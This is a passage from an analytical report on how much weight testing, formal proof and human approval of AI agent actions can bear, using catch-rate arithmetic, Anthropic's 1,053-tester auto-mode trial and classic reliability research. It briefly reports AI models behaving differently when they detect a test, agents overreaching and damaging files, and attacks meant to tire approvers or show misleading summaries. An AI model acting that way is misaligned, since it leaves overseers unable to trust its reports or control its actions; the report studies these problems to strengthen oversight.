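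A proof may also be valid but establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solutions to short programming tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones included a guarantee tied to a separate specification. About 95% included no guarantee about the result, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The prompt came from an earlier study and didn't include an instruction to write such guarantees. The mistake was to treat a program as correct because the verifier had accepted it.

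Requiring a link to the specification helps only if the specification is good. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns zero passes. In their system, which required the link, 11% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another still failed hidden tests.

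Nobody knows how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in industry. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that no one was collecting the data. Without it, an organisation can't assign a catch rate to proof as it can to a test, so it has to judge each proof by its assumptions.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proving properties of software took too much work for most projects. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that the work took a few weeks.

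Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why language models suit writing proofs. They sometimes produce nonsense, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. An expert no longer has to write each step, and nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

The two projects proved different things, so they are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and they don't rule out other bugs. Still, the drop in cost is large, and Claude also found and patched bugs before the proofs were finished.

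"It must not crash" is a convenient property because it is much the same for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. To specify the insurer's requirement that the agent must never delete a paying customer's file, someone has to know what counts as paying and where the company records it. As proof gets cheaper, writing and reviewing specifications will make up more of the cost, and a project that saves money on proof should probably spend some of it on specifications.

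### Judging a test result

Four questions help in deciding how much weight a test result can bear.

1. Were the test cases representative of real use? The insurer should draw its 300,000 files from the whole live database, including the imported ones. A result from one site may not hold at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert between them. With AI models there is the further problem that some behave differently when they detect a test.

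2. How many of the trials were independent? Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models. If all 720 were independent, the 95% limit on the success rate of such attacks would be about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario. If the repeats add nothing, *n* is 72 and the limit is about 4%.

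3. Which severity of failure did the test cover? By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that driverless cars cause no more injuries than human drivers takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. It is tempting to test for the common, mild failure and assume that the severe one will follow the same pattern, but driverless cars could have fewer minor crashes and more fatal ones.

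4. Is the tested version the one in use? A change to the model, the prompt or the tools can invalidate an old result. Anthropic compared auto mode with a rival product from OpenAI and noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Apollo Research plans to repeat its red teaming when a new version of a monitor ships or when the models it watches become riskier. An operator who can't afford a full retest after every update can at least rerun the old tests and treat the earlier limit as evidence about a similar system.

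## Estimating what a human supervisor will catch

Some failures get past every check before release, so the next step is to estimate how many of them a human supervisor would stop. In experiments, catch rates range from about 5% to about 90%, depending largely on how the work is arranged. A competent supervisor therefore won't necessarily catch nearly all failures, even when the danger would be obvious to anyone who looked.

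### Four steps to a catch

Manheim and Homewood's detection and remediation can be broken down further for a human supervisor, who has to look at a dangerous action, recognise the danger, decide to act, and act in time. For actions that reach the supervisor, the catch rate is the product of four conditional probabilities, each being the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did (the vertical bar means "given"):

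catch rate = P(looks) × P(recognises | looks) × P(decides to act | recognises) × P(acts in time | decides)

The catch rate is a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If a clerk actually reads 30% of the prompts and succeeds at the other steps 90%, 95% and 95% of the time, the catch rate is 24%. Perfect training, full authority and an instant stop button would raise it only to 30%. Getting the clerk to read 60% of the prompts would double it to 49%.

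Gaube and colleagues' framework sets out conditions for monitoring and intervention that fit the four steps fairly well and can help find the weak one. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that supervisors detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that the supervisor is able to act and that an intervention is feasible at that moment.

| Step | What it requires | How the insurer's clerk could fail |
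|---|---|---|
| Looks | Information that is available and noticeable | Clicks yes without reading the number of files |
| Recognises | Correct interpretation | Reads "41,200" and has no idea whether that is too many |
| Decides to act | Authority, skill and willingness | Suspects a mistake but doesn't want to delay the monthly clean-up |
| Acts in time | A feasible intervention | Presses stop after the four-minute run has finished |

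The operator still has to multiply the result by coverage, the share of actions that reach a supervisor, because many never do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, start with permission prompts switched off.

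### Why people stop looking

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In experiments published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and responded when it occasionally made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. An interruption such as a telephone call restored their accuracy for a while. The decrement is a problem for anyone whose main job is to watch, such as the test driver who was not watching the road before an Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

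People often miss rare things even when they can take as long as they like, so approvers may miss rare problems even though each prompt waits for an answer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. The effect may be stronger for very rare targets. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

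Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but low motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, because the radiologists had believed the cases there came from real patients.

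Many misses seem to occur because the person never looks at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes similar behaviour among people searching for rare targets, who look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. This is usually sensible, because most such searches have no target to find.

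Automation bias adds to the problem. In experiments covered by Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people monitoring simulated flight instruments with a reliable but imperfect warning aid missed events that people without the aid caught. The review found that both experts and novices showed this bias and that training and instructions did not prevent it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that AI agents encourage it because they are convenient and their fluent, confident proposals are persuasive.

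Design-time assurance can lower the supervisor's catch rate. Suppose better testing reduces dangerous approval requests from 100 in 10,000 to one in 10,000, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 15% because the approver almost never sees one. The system is much safer, since the number of dangerous actions that get through falls from 40 to 0.85 per 10,000 requests. But the approver does the same amount of work as before and stops 0.15 dangerous actions instead of 60. An operator who budgets using the catch rate measured before the improvement would greatly overestimate what supervision still adds.

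### A trial with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode (the automated check that Apollo Research had red-teamed) the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people review a coding agent's commands. For the trial, which Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when testers approved the prompt.

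The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including all but six of those the testers blocked. Allowing only for sampling error, the testers' true rate is likely between about 12% and 16%. The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue probably explains part of the drop from 17% to 5%, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Unless the vendor assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, the figures can't separate the two explanations.

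It is also unclear which step failed. If testers who read a clearly dangerous command would have recognised and blocked it 90% of the time, then only about 15% of testers read it. Alternatively, many may have read it and approved it because the environment wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. Fewer prompts would remedy the first problem, whereas the second might disappear in real work.

The catch rate was much higher in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They had just 18 decisions to make, and more than a third involved overreach. The catch rate also varied widely between actions. Only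 seven participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

The two results are compatible, and an operator should start from the study that more closely resembles the job. The 13.6% is a reasonable starting estimate for someone clicking through a long series of mostly harmless commands, and the 59.6% for someone making a few decisions where trouble is common. Supervisors' confidence can't replace these estimates, since Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission designs, including one that blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

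### How far to trust the comparison with software

Anthropic tested its own product, and the result supported a decision it wanted to make. The dangerous commands were also clear-cut, which probably favours a classifier built to recognise them. The published results don't show how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in the trial. In a blog post on the trial, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirmation prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

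An independent test of an earlier version had much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier didn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

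Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's earlier figures to a different workload. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Such cases are common in ambiguous tasks. People might do badly on them too, but the benchmark tested only the classifier.

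Anthropic also reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% doesn't measure how often users miss danger, because it depends on how many prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a user who blocked only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see danger in it. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

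To compare outcomes, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

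These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 100 and one auto-mode session in 30, the rate of detected serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% with manual approval and 0.08% with auto mode, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The field data are consistent with the trial but support it only modestly.

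The evidence is good enough to conclude that routine approval of individual commands is a weak safeguard, and that a good classifier catches more of the obvious dangers. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful expert examining one important change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a catch costs

A low catch rate also makes each catch expensive. If *q* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *t* the seconds spent on each prompt, then

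hours of work per catch = *t* / (3,600 × *q* × *c*)

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. Reading 10,000 prompts takes about 28 hours, so the operator pays for about 204 hours of work per catch at a catch rate of 13.6%, and about 556 hours at 5%. At $60 an hour, 204 hours costs about $12,000, so approval is worth its cost only if each catch prevents more than that much harm on average. The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a catch takes about two hours at the 13.6% catch rate.

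Spending longer on each prompt can reduce the total review time per unsafe request caught. In an experiment described below, volunteers with a better screen caught 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate and 33 seconds a prompt, each catch would take about 121 hours. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the same screen would probably achieve a lower catch rate in real use.

### What raises the catch rate

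**Fewer and larger decisions.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second monitor's routine referrals use up the attention that a dangerous action needs, even though that monitor looks safer. If software could narrow 10,000 prompts to 100, the person would have nearly 17 minutes for each in the same 28 hours, but would never see a danger that the software failed to refer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

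Cutting the number of prompts doesn't always help. In another of Yan's conditions, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreach actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who decided on all 18 actions. The sessions were short, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve.

Yan also let people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Only "allow" and "never" rules reduce the supervisor's work, because "ask" postpones the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions that came back to them.

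In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent. Some requests looked harmless in isolation. For example, the agent asked to send a report to an approved auditor, but it had filled the report with raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
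|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts plausibly helped further, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller screens.

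The facts came from a separate recorder of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. An agent's summary can mislead a supervisor who relies on it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The insurer's clerk would have benefited from an independent count of how many of the 41,200 customers had paid a premium that year.

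**Time.** In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Extra time helps most if the person can use it to look something up. A short delay before an action runs can also help, because people miss some rare targets by responding too hastily and correct these mistakes when they have the chance. Yan suggests a brief countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

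Supervisors who have the authority to stop a system may still be reluctant to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that its two designated supervisors might each leave the responsibility to the other. Few measurements exist of how much this authority raises the catch rate, but under the formula the rate is zero without it.

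A reviewer who reads records after the fact can take more time, compare cases and choose which to examine. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight has developers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. The insurer's 3% underpayment calls for systemic oversight.

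Such reviews also have weaknesses. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, but there were 2,493 interactions, so the tutors had to skip most of them. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, and the team used the comments to update the assistant only once.

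The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what counted as an error, and one noticed judging the same behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. A redesigned screen relieved some of the boredom by letting tutors choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with colleagues, but it didn't establish how the assistant should behave. The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not their catch rate, which nobody could have measured without an agreed standard.

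### Measuring supervisors with seeded faults

An organisation can measure its supervisors' detection rate by inserting seeded faults (known, harmless test failures) into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's trial and the mammogram study both did this, and Evans and colleagues suggest making it a routine part of quality control.

The faults should come from the list of possible failures, with several for each class. Before inserting them, the organisation has to agree on the correct response to each and make sure that approving one does no damage. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text on the screen. In the hospital, the software blocked official reports on the inserted cases and told radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal result.

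The organisation should also include some harmless but unusual cases to measure false alarms, and spread the faults across early and late hours, and quiet and busy days. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they oversee an agent varies with the risk, their trust in the agent and time pressure.

Fifty seeded faults give only a rough estimate. If supervisors catch 35 of them, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range from about 56% to 81%. An approver who handles 200 requests a day, including one seeded fault, would take 50 working days to produce that result. If only one real request in 10,000 is dangerous, the approver would see faults about 50 times as often as without the test, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Seeding faults at the real rate would take one approver 2,500 working days. A large team can spread the faults over more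 requests, but a small team should treat its result as closer to an upper limit.

Recording the step at which each miss occurred is worthwhile. Software can log whether the supervisor opened the details, which roughly indicates whether they looked. A short interview afterwards, with the same case on the screen, shows whether the supervisor can recognise the danger when asked to look for it. A test that ends when the supervisor clicks "deny" covers only the first three steps. To test the last step, the organisation needs a drill in which a simulated system keeps running until someone stops it.

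Seeded faults are less dependable as a way to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback increased detection. The bursts also produced more false alarms. An organisation that tries them should measure the catch rate separately, during ordinary work, because the rate during a burst will overstate it.

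## Combining the two estimates

Suppose an organisation finds that its tests miss 10% of dangerous failures and its supervisors miss 20%. The share that gets past both is 2%, the product of the two rates, only if supervisors are as likely to catch the failures that tests miss as any others. If some failures are hard for both to catch, more than 2% will get through.

### The covariance formula

Imagine that half of the possible failures are easy to catch and half are hard.

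| Failures | Tests miss | People miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Hard half | 18% | 36% | 6.48% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.28% |

The true figure is about 3.3%, well above the 2% that multiplying the averages gives. Hard failures are half of the original list but 90% of those that get past the tests, so people miss about 33% of the failures that actually reach them. The general rule is

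P(both miss) = average miss rate of tests × average miss rate of people + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together. For each failure, the tests' miss rate differs from its average by some amount, and so does people's. The covariance is the average product of these two differences. Here the tests' miss rate is 8 percentage points from its average in each half and people's is 16 points from its average, always in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.16, or 1.28%, which is the difference between 2% and 3.28%.

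If people are strong where the tests are weak, the covariance is negative. Suppose people miss 36% of the failures that are easy for the tests to catch and 4% of those that are hard. Their average miss rate is still 20%, but only 0.7% of failures get past both the tests and the people. A supervisor with a higher average miss rate can therefore be the better choice. One who misses 56% of the easy failures and 4% of the hard ones has an average miss rate of 30%, but only 0.9% of failures get past both.

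The formula assumes that, for any one failure, a miss by the tests doesn't itself make a miss by people more likely. An organisation that knows only the two averages can't calculate the covariance. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller average, so in this example that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The organisation can get a better estimate by estimating both rates for each class of failure, multiplying them within each class and then averaging the results. This estimate will usually still be too low, because some failures within a class are harder to catch than others.

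### Programs written twice

Researchers worked out this problem for software that separate teams had written to the same specification. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two separate draws both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

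P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so even teams that never communicate will produce programs that tend to fail together. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

The effect can be very large when hard cases are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs, and a randomly chosen program fails on each of the rest with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

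Real programs also fail together. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Groups of three versions that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls correlated failure a robust result, which experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated.

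Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance in the original model becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In theory, two versions can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in advance for a real system.

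They add that the same mathematics describes two searches for faults, or two people doing the same task. It should therefore apply to testing and supervision, but someone has to measure the size of the covariance, and this is often not done for AI models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) observes that research on safeguards for language models combines them without measuring whether their errors differ.

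### Dependence in the 1,053-tester trial

Anthropic's trial, in which paid testers and an automated check each judged the same dangerous commands, allows a rough look at dependence.

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If people and the check had caught commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, if the 1,053 results were independent of one another. One possible explanation is that the commands the check missed also looked more innocent to people.

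Having people review every command in addition to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At one dangerous prompt in 10,000 and ten seconds a prompt, as in the earlier example, each extra catch would take about 4,900 hours of reading. It would still take about 1,900 hours if the reviewers' misses were independent of the check's, so most of the reading time comes from how few dangerous commands the check misses.

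Both layers in this trial work at runtime. It illustrates dependence but doesn't measure the dependence between testing before release and supervision afterwards.

### When a person sees the machine's answer

The layers may also influence each other, which would violate the condition behind the covariance formula. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled a person searching X-rays for breast cancer with software that marks suspicious areas. Their numbers are illustrative, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

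| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Software misses | Person misses, if software marks the cancer | Person misses, if software doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the person misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because the person finds most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though difficult cancers are much rarer. With perfect software, the person would still miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has marked.

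The key quantity in their model is how much the person's miss rate rises when the software fails. The rise is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. Improvements are worth most where this rise is large, the software often fails and the cases are reasonably common.

Strigini and colleagues warn that the model predicts the effects of small changes better than those of large ones, because people may change how they work as the software improves. For example, a person may fail to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues caution that calling this "over-reliance" may misdescribe the cause and lead to remedies that don't work.

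### A complex channel and a simple one

Multiplying is safe in one important case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe without the other. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail when needed, however long it ran. One example is the shutdown system at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and a simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

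Let *p*A be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and *p*B the probability that B is not perfect. Then

P(system fails when needed) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The system can fail only if A fails and B has a flaw. Whether B has a flaw depends on its whole design, not on how difficult a particular case is. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which a flawed B fails every time A does.

The bound holds only if the two channels share almost no equipment and "perfect" means free of the dangerous failure itself, not just faithful to the specification. It also assumes that *p*A and *p*B are known, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and doubt about one can increase doubt about the other. For example, if A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too.

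Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term *C* for causes that could defeat both channels, which makes the limit approximately *C* + *p*A × *p*B. In their example, *C* is one in 100,000, *p*A is one in 1,000 and *p*B is one in 100, so the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. If engineers improved both *p*A and *p*B to one in 10,000, the product would become a thousand times smaller, but the total would only halve because *C* would remain. Further work on either channel would then help much less than work on the causes they share. Five years later, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) were still looking for better ways to handle linked doubts.

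In 2005, an Airbus A340 ran short of fuel in the tanks feeding its engines, although other tanks held plenty. Both of the computers controlling the fuel pumps had faults, and the one the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistake about how to judge a computer's health.

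The insurer's cap on deletions could serve as channel B. Suppose one run in 1,000 would wrongly delete more than 5,000 files, and engineers put the chance of any flaw in the cap at one in 100. The chance of a run doing such damage is then at most one in 100,000, plus an allowance for shared causes. The cap would also stop some legitimate large runs, since either channel can halt the system. The clerk can't replace the cap in this calculation, because nobody can plausibly claim that a person will never miss anything.

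### Bainbridge's ironies

The examples so far have mostly treated the supervisor's ability as fixed, but Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation reduces it. Writing mainly about industrial processes, Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Better design makes failures rarer, but the remaining ones are harder to handle, so the supervisor needs more skill and gets less practice.

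An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may have become inexperienced. Understanding of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that. The paper is a short review and doesn't estimate how quickly skill is lost.

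Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm must act with much less information. Automation can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. People remain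 impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a reason to give them work that can wait.

### When the combined system still improves

Let *T* be the share of failures that get past testing and *S* the share of those that supervisors miss. The share that gets past both is then *T* × *S*. If better testing lowers *T* while *S* rises, the system improves as long as the product falls.

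In the first example, *T* is 10%, *S* is about 33% and the product is 3.28%. If better tests halve *T* to 5%, the system is safer unless supervisors miss more than 66% of what reaches them. If *T* falls to 3%, the system is safer even if supervisors catch nothing.

A small decline in supervision can outweigh an improvement in testing that affects only easy failures. Suppose engineers improve the tests until they catch every easy failure but no more of the hard ones. The tests' average miss rate falls from 10% to 9%, but the joint rate falls only from 3.28% to 3.24%. If supervisors then lose a little practice and miss 37% of hard failures instead of 36%, the joint rate rises to 3.33%, higher than before the tests were improved. Lowering the tests' miss rate on hard failures from 18% to 16% would also have brought their average to 9%, but with supervisors unchanged, the joint rate would have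 fallen to 2.92%.

This calculation covers only failures that testing could have caught. Supervisors who are out of practice may also do worse on failures that arise after release, such as those caused by a changed environment, so total harm could rise even when the product of the two estimates falls.

### Faults that neither search found

The two-reviewer estimate from specification review works for any two searches, and the covariance formula explains when it goes wrong. Suppose one search finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The same reasoning gives

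estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the searches found 50 different faults out of an estimated 60, so about 10 remain. This estimate is rough, because chance alone means the true total could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70.

Shared blind spots can cause a much larger error. Suppose there are 100 faults, and neither search can find 40 of them because nobody involved knows about the insurer's merger. The searches could still find 40 and 30 faults with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. But 50 faults would remain, instead of the estimated 10.

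Milder dependence also biases the estimate. If there were 1,000 faults with the easy and hard miss rates from the first example, the two searches would find about 900 and 800, with 733 in common. The estimate would be 982 faults, only 2% too low, but it would imply that 15 faults remain unfound when the true number is 33. If the searches had opposite strengths, the estimate would be too high. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, similarly conclude that the value of combining searches depends on both how good each one is and how much they overlap.

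Comparing testing with supervision in this way takes extra work, because engineers fix the faults that testing finds and supervisors never see them. The organisation can plant harmless copies of two groups of faults in supervisors' work: those that testing caught, and those that testing missed and were found later. If supervisors catch a much smaller share of the second group, testing and supervision tend to miss the same kinds of fault. Multiplying the tests' miss rate by the supervisors' miss rate on the second group gives an estimate of how often a fault gets past both. This estimate may still be too low, because the sample can't include faults that nobody has found.

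## Counting on an operator's response: aircraft and industrial plants

Safety analysts often assume a supervisor's miss rate instead of measuring it. When engineers study a possible failure in an aircraft or a chemical plant, they may give the design credit for the pilot or operator noticing the failure and responding correctly. They then rate the failure as less dangerous, so the software behind it can go through less checking before release. This credit moves safety effort from design-time assurance to runtime supervision.

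### How credit lowers the standard

In aviation, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988, describes this as an inverse relationship between probability and severity. The severity rating also usually decides how thoroughly developers must check the software under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software.

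| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

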